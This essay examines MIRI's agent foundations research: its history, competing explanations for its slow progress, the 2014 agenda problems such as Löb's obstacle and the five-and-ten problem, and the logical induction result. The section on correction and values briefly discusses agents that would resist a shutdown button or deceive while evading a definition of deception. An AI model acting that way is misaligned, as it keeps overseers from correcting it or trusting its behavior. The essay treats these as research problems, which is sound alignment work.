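# What MIRI's agent foundations research shows about how far talented theorists can get on their own

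## What was MIRI's agent foundations program, and what could its record tell us?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. For about a decade it employed mathematicians and computer scientists to look for a general theory of reasoning and decision-making. They worked mostly on paper, and MIRI hoped the theory would let engineers build very capable AI safely. The researchers proved some notable theorems but did not find the theory. MIRI now writes that its "efforts failed to prevent the current emergency", and it campaigns for a halt to AI development.

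The underlying problem is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. Writers use the word in slightly different ways. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames alignment as how to create agents that act in accordance with their user's intentions. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which set out MIRI's program, reserves "aligned" for smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. A system that faithfully serves a malicious user would therefore be aligned under the 2018 definition but not the 2014 one. In this literature, an agent is anything one can usefully describe as choosing actions to pursue goals, such as a person or a chess program.

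Agent foundations research seeks a precise general theory of how agents reason, decide and model a world they are part of. The agenda dates from December 2014. MIRI adopted the name in July 2016 to distinguish this work from another agenda it was starting in parallel, according to a later note on its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

### What the theory was for

Soares and Fallenstein's case for having a theory before the machine exists begins with the weakness of testing. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on the computer's circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The algorithm would not have found that trick in a simulation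 containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A powerful search can exploit anything in its surroundings, including things its designers never thought to put in the test.

The trouble gets worse when a system is smarter than its testers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing, plus a hunch that good behavior will continue, is not enough, and that the builders need to understand precisely why the system should work. That understanding includes an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an account of why this particular system will solve it. MIRI started with the statement of the problem because the account has to wait until somebody has a design.

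Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a machine's calculation follows necessarily from the last, and no chess move does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies and works back from the ends of the branches. The full tree is far too large to build, but Shannon's description makes clear what a practical chess program is approximating. Without it, a programmer would struggle to justify trusting any shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of theoretical foundation for general intelligence.

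This makes the program hard to evaluate, because it could have succeeded without producing a working machine, and its theorems could have been excellent but about the wrong thing.

### An old institute, a much younger research program

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, the goal was to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had realized that aligning such a system with human values would be a separate problem, and the institute began to work on it. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built a community: Yudkowsky wrote the essays that led to the web forum LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and moved to full-time technical research. In 2017 its leaders, by then more worried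 that advanced AI might come soon, added a new and mostly private program, which they judged a failure in 2020. From 2023 MIRI put policy and communications first. At the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team left to continue as independent researchers, as MIRI (2024) announced.

MIRI had a team working on the mathematics of alignment for far less than the twenty-plus years of its history. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the first research workshop, a week on logic, probability and reflection, in November 2012. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, reviewed the institute in 2016, it described the research program as still fairly new and most of the research staff as fairly recent hires. The same review credits MIRI with writing about alignment in depth as early as 2001, when few others did. That early writing did a lot to define the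 problem, but it didn't come from a team proving mathematical results.

MIRI's leaders knew this at the time. Luke Muehlhauser, the director in 2013, told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that the move to mathematical research had been the goal "for roughly a decade". Until then MIRI had split its effort between research, rationality training and the conference, as MIRI (2013) explained when it dropped the last two. Later that year, in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky described the work as if it were just starting. He summed up the mission as "just go do it", and the strategy as gathering people who could map the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them.

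Even a decade overstates how long agent foundations was MIRI's main work. In its 2020 update, MIRI described the research it began in 2017 as its largest focus of the preceding few years. So agent foundations was the main line of work for four or five years, then continued alongside other work for about seven more.

The standard for success also changed. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein allowed that smarter-than-human AI might be decades away, and argued that the work would be useful whether such AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. In 2024, MIRI said it had parted with the team because Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work yielding significant results in the time available. That judgment depends on the deadline as well as the pace of the work. Some of what people call MIRI's failure comes from the deadline moving closer, since a pace that would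 be respectable with fifty years to go is hopeless with only ten.

### When a failure is evidence

MIRI's frankest written account of why its research failed concerns its private program, not agent foundations. In MIRI's 2020 update, Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", and that he was unsure whether to blame "implementation failures on our part", the "inherent difficulty of the domain" or "flaws in the underlying theory". He was unsure even though he had been inside the project and knew what his colleagues had tried. An outsider trying to explain failures anywhere in the public record of agent foundations has to consider the same three explanations and a few more, with much less information.

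A failure supports one explanation over its rivals only to the extent that the explanation made the failure more likely than they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) illustrates this with a doctor who asks whether a brain tumor would account for a patient's symptoms or whether a minor stroke is the more likely cause. If both nearly always cause a headache, then a headache is good reason to think something is wrong but no reason to favor the tumor over the stroke. The doctor needs a symptom that one of them causes and the other usually doesn't.

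An observation x favors hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 when P(x | H1), the probability of x if H1 is true, is greater than P(x | H2). The ratio of the two measures the strength of the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of H1 against H2 after observing x are the prior odds multiplied by that ratio.

Some invented numbers illustrate this for MIRI. Suppose slow progress was 90% likely whether the problems were too hard or too few people worked on them. The likelihood ratio is 1, so learning that progress was slow leaves the odds between those two explanations unchanged. Now suppose a large, well-funded group also spent five years on the same problems and made no progress. If that was 80% likely given very hard problems and 20% likely given that MIRI just had too few people, the ratio is 4. Someone who started at even odds should now put 80% on the problems being too hard.

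Not everyone accepts the law of likelihood, the principle that the ratio measures evidence. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) rejects it as an account of evidence and notes that its defenders generally restrict it to simple statistical hypotheses, which give every outcome a definite probability. "The problems were too hard" doesn't do that, so any number attached to it is a guess, and reasonable people will guess differently. A rough comparison is still worth making, because the usual mistake is to notice that gifted people failed and settle on a favorite explanation that predicts failure, without comparing it with others.

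### Six explanations and where they part

All the serious explanations of MIRI's slow progress predict slow progress, so that fact alone can't choose between them. Each also predicts something narrower.

1. The problems were hard. Theories this deep come rarely and slowly, whoever is looking. In that case the very best people should get stuck in the same places as everybody else, including strong logicians with no connection to MIRI, and adding more of them should not help much.

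2. Too little work went in. One commenter on *What just happened: a retrospective of AI alignment* takes this view, saying that only a few people, some academics and MIRI among them, have come close to trying for a physics-like theory of intelligence. Output per researcher-year (one person working full time for a year) should then look ordinary beside other young theoretical fields, and total output should rise roughly in step with hiring.

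3. Recruitment was narrow and the group insular. Timelines quotes the institute in 2009 describing LessWrong as a key venue for recruitment. Open Philanthropy worried in 2016 about the staff's limited contact with mainstream academia and, one recent hire aside, their very slight hands-on experience of machine learning. If this was the obstacle, a newcomer from a neighboring discipline should be able to solve one of the problems fairly quickly, or point to an old paper that already had.

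4. There was no empirical feedback, meaning no experiments or working systems to show whether an idea was right. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says of his own work in the field that it is hard even to think how experiments would be relevant. A long reply to the essay objects that experiments are how one finds out whether the mathematics describes anything real. This explanation predicts lopsided progress. Theorems keep arriving, because one can check a proof without a laboratory, while arguments about which definitions capture real agents go on for years with nothing to end them.

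5. The approach was mistaken. Perhaps no compact theory of intelligence exists. Another commenter on the retrospective thinks intelligence is probably too complicated for good physics-like theories. Or perhaps the theory exists but has little to do with the AI that companies actually build. Either way the telling cases are the successes: where the researchers did solve a problem, people trying to make real systems safe should know of the solution and find no use for it.

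6. The researchers were not able enough. Yudkowsky and Soares have come round to a strong form of this, holding that people should enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the abler minds that result. It predicts a steep slope. Give people the same time, training and methods, and a handful of the ablest should produce nearly all the progress, with somebody abler still getting past the point where they stopped.

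Of the possible explanations for limited progress, the difficulty of the problem and the researchers' lack of ability are the easiest to confuse, because a problem is only hard relative to whoever is working on it. Comparing the best researchers with the merely very good ones can help distinguish the two. If the best do much better, there is some reason to expect more from people who are better still. There is less reason to expect this if they all get stuck at the same point, although a mind well outside the human range might still get past it, and no record of human researchers can rule that out.

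The six explanations are also compatible with each other. A small group can face a hard problem, hire from too small a pool and have no experiments to correct it, all at the same time. We can hope to learn roughly how much each factor contributed.

MIRI's choice of problems makes its record harder to interpret. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems they considered tractable, meaning concrete and open to immediate progress. Slow progress on such problems is more surprising than slow progress on alignment as a whole, and it at least suggests that they misjudged which problems were tractable. They also chose problems that few others were working on and that ordinary AI research might never solve. This was a sensible way for a small institute to avoid duplicating effort, but it meant that no larger group was working on the same problems. Such a group's progress would have helped show whether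 the problems were hard or MIRI had too few people working on them.

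## Which problems did the researchers try to solve?

The 2014 agenda grew out of three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent will let people fix it, since early versions are bound to contain mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein found more workable problems under the first question than under the other two. Four of their six research topics address it: models of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about smarter successors. MIRI called this group highly reliable agent design. The remaining topics were how to correct an agent and how it could learn human values.

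### Agents that are part of the world

Most of these problems arise because an agent is part of the world it acts on. Two MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant, later explained this in *Embedded Agency* (2019) by comparing two invented characters. Alexei plays a video game using a screen and buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy has no such interface because she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't carry a full model of it, and she is made of the same material as everything else in it. MIRI calls anything in Emmy's position an embedded agent, a term that covers every real person or machine.

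The best existing theory of ideal reasoning describes an agent like Alexei, who stands outside the world he reasons about. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff imagined a predictor that receives a stream of bits from its environment and guesses the next one. It considers every computer program that could be producing the stream. A program ℓ bits long gets an initial weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations start with more weight, and the predictor drops programs whose output stops matching what it sees. Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) adds actions and rewards, and picks whatever action leads to the highest expected total reward under those weights. The MIRI researchers accepted that nobody could run AIXI, but objected that it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Its list of possible worlds therefore leaves out any world that contains AIXI.

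The world-models problem is to describe how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. That means deciding which possible worlds the agent should consider, which of them it should treat as more likely at the start, and what counts as doing well. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if the true world is not among those the agent considers, it still predicts almost as well as the best predictor it has, but its beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and it may be wrong about what causes what.

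Another problem was how to specify a goal that still makes sense when a machine's model of the world changes. Suppose somebody tells a machine to produce diamond, and defines diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. Then the machine learns quantum physics, and its new model doesn't have atoms among its basic parts. In 2014 there was no general method for determining what "diamond" refers to in the new model.

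Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. The problem is to find rules for assigning sensible probabilities to such facts. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box that has one opening where a ball goes in, two where it might come out, and a complicated Rube Goldberg machine in between. Standard probability theory can represent the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box. It can't represent the uncertainty of someone who has the full blueprint and still can't tell where the ball will come out, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows everything that follows from its design.

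Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the obvious repair, which is to start with rough probabilities for mathematical statements and update them whenever somebody proves one. For any sufficiently rich theory, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all of the theory's consequences. So a reasoner that a computer could run starts with no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs oscillate as it learns of new proofs. MIRI later addressed the problem with a different approach, called logical induction.

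### Löb's theorem and the successor nobody can vouch for

An AI might build a smarter AI, or rewrite itself into one. The problem MIRI called Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, is how an agent can have good reason to trust a successor smarter than itself. The agent can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because an agent that could do that would already be as smart as the successor.

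MIRI studied this first in formal logic, partly because engineers already use formal proof when they need very high confidence, as in autopilot software. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that would approve building similar agents, which would approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The two did the original work and refined it at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, was an obstacle to their approach.

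Let T be a system of axioms and rules at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. People who rely on T assume that whatever it proves is true. But Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that T can prove anyway.

The short proof uses Gödel's methods to build a sentence L that refers to itself. In T, L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".

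1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P", because that is what L amounts to. T also proves that it proves L, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give a proof of P. T is strong enough to reproduce this whole argument, so T proves □L → □P.
2. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Combined with step 1, this means T proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
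4. Therefore T proves □L, and by step 2 it proves P.

Suppose a parent agent is deciding whether to build a successor. Both agents use T, and both take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.

1. By reading the successor's design, the parent can prove that whenever the successor takes an action b, T proves that b is safe.
2. Before building it, the parent needs something slightly different: whenever the successor takes b, b really is safe.
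3. To get from one to the other it needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that only when T already proves b safe.
5. So the parent has to establish the safety of the successor's actions one at a time, in advance. If it could do that, it would have no need of a smarter successor.

The Löbian obstacle is that a parent agent can't infer "my successor will be right" from "my successor will have a proof". This is true even though the parent has no reason to distrust the successor, since both use the same reasoning and the parent already acts on it.

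Adding the missing step as a new axiom doesn't help. A larger system, T′, can contain the axiom that everything T proves is true, but then the same problem arises for a successor that uses T′. If the axiom covers T′ itself, then T′ proves □P → P even when P is "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T′ then proves that 0 = 1, and from there it can prove any action safe. The parent could instead build a successor with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But then each generation reasons less powerfully than the one before, and the chain ends after finitely many steps.

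An agent can also fail by trusting its successors too easily. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes agents that put off an important task forever. Today's agent leaves the task because it is confident that tomorrow's agent will do it, and tomorrow's agent reasons the same way. *Vingean Reflection* explains that one of the first proposed ways around the Löbian obstacle had this flaw.

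The researchers knew from the beginning that their most clearly defined problem might partly reflect their choice to study agents that rely on proof, rather than a difficulty with trust itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would actually approve their successors. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that many of the Gödelian difficulties carry over to early probabilistic versions of logic.

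### Five dollars or ten

In decision theory, the problem is to find a procedure that, given an agent, a world that contains it and some preferences, identifies the best action the agent could take. The usual method is to ask what would happen after each action and choose the one with the best result. But a deterministic agent will take only one of those actions, and nobody has a good theory of what "would happen" if a fixed program did something it doesn't do.

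Soares and Fallenstein show how standard causal reasoning fails in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In their example, a program plays against an exact copy of itself. The two can't affect each other, so causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection. Both programs defect, even though they were always going to make the same move and would have done better by cooperating. One could add a rule that copies move together, but that requires defining a copy. It is unclear whether the definition should include the same algorithm in another programming language, or a program that makes the same move as the first program 98% of the time.

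The five-and-ten problem has no second player. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant's agent knows its own source code and the world's. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The world pays out whatever the agent takes.

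With enough time to search, this agent takes the 5, even though anyone would expect it to take the 10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent, searching long enough, finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent's program makes it take the 5.
3. That makes P true. The agent took the 5 and got 5, so the first half holds. The second half begins "if it takes the 10", which it doesn't do, and in formal logic a conditional with a false first part counts as true.
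4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can verify steps 1 to 3, which means it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves P. The agent finds that proof and takes the five dollars.

If the agent takes the 5, the statement "if I take the 10, I get 0" is logically true, because logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false. The statement is still misleading as a guide to choosing between the two bills, since an agent that took the 10 would get 10. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent made it by thinking more.

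Demski and Garrabrant consider several natural fixes. An agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs, shortest proofs first, takes the ten in this simple world. But if the world's program is harder to follow, the correct proof gets longer while the bad one barely does, so the agent finds the bad one first. Adding a little uncertainty doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still make the same mistake about that case. And an agent that is unsure about its own hardware may conclude that it would turn right at a fork only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, and so always go left.

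Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally works better, but the agent then learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. A single random theft might benefit the applicant because the interviewer can't foresee it, but an applicant who is the sort of person who steals wouldn't get the job.

### Correction and values

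A corrigible agent lets people correct it, or even helps them do so. But nearly any goal gives an agent some reason to stop people from changing that goal. The problem is to find a kind of reasoning that takes into account that the agent itself may be dangerously flawed.

The researchers used a shutdown button as a small test case. An agent that gets more of what it wants by staying on has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. Its designers can make shutdown attractive, but if they overdo it, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. They need to give the agent preferences that make it shut down when somebody presses the button but leave it indifferent to whether anyone does. The larger problem was to build agents with no motive to deceive. Penalties for deception don't solve it. Soares and Fallenstein expected a capable agent to find behavior that was deceptive but didn't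 meet the technical definition of deception.

Value learning is the problem of building a system that learns from examples what people care about. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and a powerful system could satisfy that rule with animatronic dolls. In their 2014 agenda, MIRI's researchers called for methods that would detect when the examples fit more than one rule and ask the operators which one they meant.

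Demski and Garrabrant added the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. A system that searches many possible programs for one that does well may select a program that itself pursues some goal. To be selected, that program only has to do well on the cases the search checks.

### Why anyone thought these puzzles mattered

People choose ten dollars over a smaller sum without difficulty, so something in human decision-making handles the case, but nobody can write down what it is. If the theory of choice fails when the only task is to pick the larger sum, its users don't understand choice as well as they thought. Demski and Garrabrant write that their worry is not that future machines will get into trouble by deducing their own actions, and no engineer expects a robot to turn down ten dollars because of Löb's theorem.

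Garrabrant has defended the use of proof-based agents in similar terms, in reply to critics who concluded from these models that MIRI expected advanced AI to run on formal logic. He said proof-based agents were the most fruitful models available at the time because the researchers could say things about them. The researchers wanted to understand agency in general and were willing to use any model that helped, however little it resembled a real agent. This is a respectable way to do theory, and physicists often work this way. But it depends on the difficulties coming from agency rather than from proof, and Armstrong's remark about probabilistic agents put that in question.

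The fullest attempt by an outsider to reconstruct MIRI's reasoning came in 2017 from Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. Dewey and his colleagues had put more than a hundred hours into writing down detailed versions of the case. None of them persuaded him or seemed to capture what MIRI believed, so he fell back on a simple one with five parts:

1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and with many kinds of system people won't be able to step in once it is capable enough.
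2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide don't really know what they are doing, and will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of such a system are likely to leave it catastrophically misaligned.
4. So without such a description a catastrophe is likely, and the right course is to understand the subject deeply, beginning with the description.
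5. The case doesn't rest on any particular way that AI might fail, or on which of MIRI's problems would prevent it. Deep understanding is valuable because it guards against failures that nobody has thought of.

People who asked which disaster a solution to the five-and-ten problem would avert tended to be frustrated because, as the fifth point explains, MIRI wasn't offering that kind of answer. Dewey thought MIRI's case resembled the one for basic science, where people such as Faraday, Einstein and Turing felt that something had no good explanation and went on to find things nobody could have predicted. He had serious doubts about whether that argument worked here. Even someone who accepts every step of MIRI's case learns only that a theory would be valuable, and could still wonder whether these problems lead to it.

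Soares and Fallenstein doubted that ordinary AI research would solve these problems, because researchers might be able to build a smarter-than-human system with flawed methods, such as causal reasoning that leads an agent to defect against its own copy.

### Which problems had a finish line

Of the problems on the agenda, the Löbian obstacle was the most like an ordinary mathematical problem. A solution would be a consistent formal system, and a rule for acting on it, that let an agent approve a successor as strong as itself without predicting the successor's individual actions. Any competent logician could check a proposed solution. The shutdown button problem was almost as well defined, because an agent's preferences determine whether it would gain by pressing the button itself or by keeping others from pressing it.

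Decision theory had test cases but no general standard for judging proposals. A good theory should take ten dollars over five and cooperate with a copy of itself, and getting either case wrong counted against a proposal. But a proposal that got every known case right might still fail on a new one, and the agenda's question was only whether anyone could formalize this reasoning "in a satisfactory way".

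On logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein admitted that it was unclear which properties a good set of starting probabilities should have, or even which were possible. Marcus Hutter and colleagues, for example, had already defined a set with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computation could approximate it.

The world-models problem was at an even earlier stage. Soares and Fallenstein asked "What, formally, is the induction problem" that an embedded agent faces, so stating the problem precisely would have been most of the result. They also wrote that a formal definition of corrigibility "remains elusive", and they called one question about values, what to do when unsure what is right, philosophical rather than technical. They chose the problems because they considered them tractable, but they were less sure that anyone could fully solve them.

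## What did logical induction achieve, and where does it stop?

A breakthrough on logical uncertainty looked unlikely because nobody had agreed on what a solution would be. In September 2016, five people at MIRI published what they called a partial solution, which is probably the best-known result of MIRI's agent foundations research. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising those probabilities while a slower process searches for proofs.

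Ordinary probability theory can't handle this kind of uncertainty because it requires anything that A implies to be at least as probable as A. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then in formal logic that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the rule has to be equally sure of both. Philosophers and statisticians had known about this problem since at least 1950. Suspending the rule until somebody proves the implication doesn't settle what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

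Garrabrant and his co-authors collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner in this position. They designed their method around only two of them: a computer can run it, and no quick betting strategy can take unlimited money from it. They then proved that ten of the others follow.

### A market in mathematical statements

The setup is a theorem prover that runs forever. By day n it has produced a finite list of statements, D_n, and it never withdraws a statement. In the paper's standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

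A market runs alongside it and posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents for sentence φ on day n, written P_n(φ) = 0.75, therefore amounts to a probability of 75%. The market has to buy and sell at the prices it posts.

Each trader is a betting strategy that a computer can work out quickly, meaning that its computing time on day n can't exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Each day, the trader produces a formula that determines its purchases and sales from the prices up to and including that day's. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can produce only a tiny change in the trades.

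*Logical Induction* uses "worlds" to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world labels every sentence true or false, consistently with the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and labels everything in D_n true. On any day many worlds are still possible, and each gives the trader's holdings a value.

A trader exploits the market if those values, taken over all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it makes unlimited gains while risking a limited loss. A market that no efficiently computable trader exploits meets the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

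A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever fails the criterion, because a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. If the prover proves the statement on day t, the trader has risked at most 50t cents by then, and from that day on it gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the prover produces "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only on proof, its prices would reflect provability, and a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted would be worthless, as would its negation. Valuing shares by worlds lets such sentences have probabilities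 above zero and makes the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

The logical induction criterion weakens an older standard for rational belief. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Avoiding every Dutch book would literally require knowing all mathematics, since a bookmaker who knows a theorem you don't can take your money. Garrabrant and colleagues require only protection against bookmakers whose strategies a computer can produce in polynomial time.

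### How the program sets its prices

It isn't obvious that any computable market could meet this standard, because infinitely many traders take part and each sees the prices before trading. The paper's program deals with them in four steps.

1. It lists the traders. The program goes through every pair of a computer program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the computer program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if no valid order comes out in time, it counts that as no trade. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.

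2. It limits their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, the program makes a version that can never lose more than b dollars in any world still possible. It does this by shrinking orders that would overspend and by stopping the trader altogether once its losses reach b. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so a version with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.

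3. It combines them into one large trader, which the paper calls the trading firm. The kth trader with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and joins on day k. With these weights the firm can't lose more than $2 in total. If any single trader could make unlimited gains, the firm would too, since it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position.

4. It finds prices at which the firm can make almost nothing. The firm's order is a known, continuous function of today's prices. Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and cuts off the result at $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and none of these can make a profit.

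Exact fixed points may involve irrational numbers, so the program searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. In total, the firm makes less than $1. No efficient trader exploits the market, because if one did, the firm's gains would be unlimited.

An example with one sentence and invented numbers shows how the fourth step works. Suppose the firm would buy one share at 8 cents or less and sell one at 12 cents or more, with the order changing steadily in between. At 8 cents, the rule adds a dollar to the price and cuts the result back to $1. At $1, the firm sells, which sends the price to $0. At 10 cents, the firm does nothing and the price doesn't change, so 10 cents is the fixed point. Applying the rule repeatedly would only bounce the price between $0 and $1, so the program has to search for the fixed point instead.

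Continuity guarantees that some price balances the traders' orders. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price under 50 cents and sell at any other, no price would balance their orders. But a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

### Betting on distant digits of pi

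The paper's recurring example uses digits of pi that are too far out to compute in practice. The Ackermann function grows so fast that its values for the pairs (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) are 3, 7 and 61, while the value for (4,4) is far too long to write down. The nth sentence is "digit number Ack(n,n) of pi is a 7". These sentences are quick to write, and the theorem prover will eventually settle each of them, but long after day n.

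Suppose the market kept pricing these sentences at 6 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the prover to settle the sentence, and then buy a share in a later one. After a thousand purchases it would have spent $60 and, if one sentence in ten is true, collected about $100. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so its risk stays limited while its profit grows forever. If the market asked 15 cents instead, another trader could sell a thousand shares for $150 and pay out about $100. Only a price that approaches 10 cents shuts out both kinds of trader.

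The theorem behind this applies only if the sentences look random, meaning that no quick method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subset in which the share of true sentences differs from one tenth. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi behave this way, so the result for pi depends on that assumption. If a quick method did exist, some trader would use it and the prices would come to reflect it.

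The theorem concerns the price of the nth sentence on day n, as n grows. Early in the sequence the price can be anything, but for large n it is close to 10 cents, even though that digit may not be computed until very far in the future. Once the sentence is proved or disproved, its price goes to $1 or $0.

### What else the criterion guarantees

Most of the proofs work by contradiction. They describe a trader who would profit forever if the prices lacked some good property, which would mean that the market failed the criterion.

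Convergence is the simplest case. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one. So the price of every sentence must settle to a limit.

Those limits are coherent, meaning they obey all the laws of probability. The limit is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. If φ implies ψ, then φ's limit is no higher than ψ's. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because no program computes the limits. The program computes only each day's prices, which are slightly inconsistent.

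In 2012, Abram Demski already had a method that was coherent in the limit. This is a weak requirement by itself, because a program could assign every sentence a probability of zero until the prover reached it and still get every theorem right in the end. It is harder to assign the right probabilities before the proofs arrive.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. For any particular input, running the program proves it. A logical inductor's price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved formulas had kept turning out to be right. The prices also become consistent with the logical relations between sentences. For example, the prices for "the output is 0",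 "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to $1, even while nobody can tell which is true.

The market's probabilities are also well calibrated, within limits. Among sentences priced near 80 cents, the fraction that are true approaches about 80%, provided it approaches anything. It may not. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where every sentence in a block shares one unpredictable truth value. Fifty cents is the right price for each sentence, but after a true block of a billion, nearly all the sentences priced at 50 cents so far will have been true.

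Logical inductors also handle questions about themselves. As n grows, the price of the sentence "on day n, the price of φ will be above 70 cents" approaches $1 on the days when the sentence is true and $0 on the days when it is clearly false. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, that price approaches 80 cents so closely as n grows that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. A person would face the same problem if a friend who could read their beliefs with a brain scanner asked, "Will you give this claim less than 80% at ten tomorrow?"

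A logical inductor also has a form of self-trust. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it now gives φ a probability of at least about 95%. The theorem makes an exception for paradoxical sentences, where such trust would be a mistake. This is a probabilistic version of the step that Löb's theorem denied to the parent agent, from "my successor will have a proof" to "my successor will be right". But it covers only the inductor's own later probabilities, not those of a successor with a different design.

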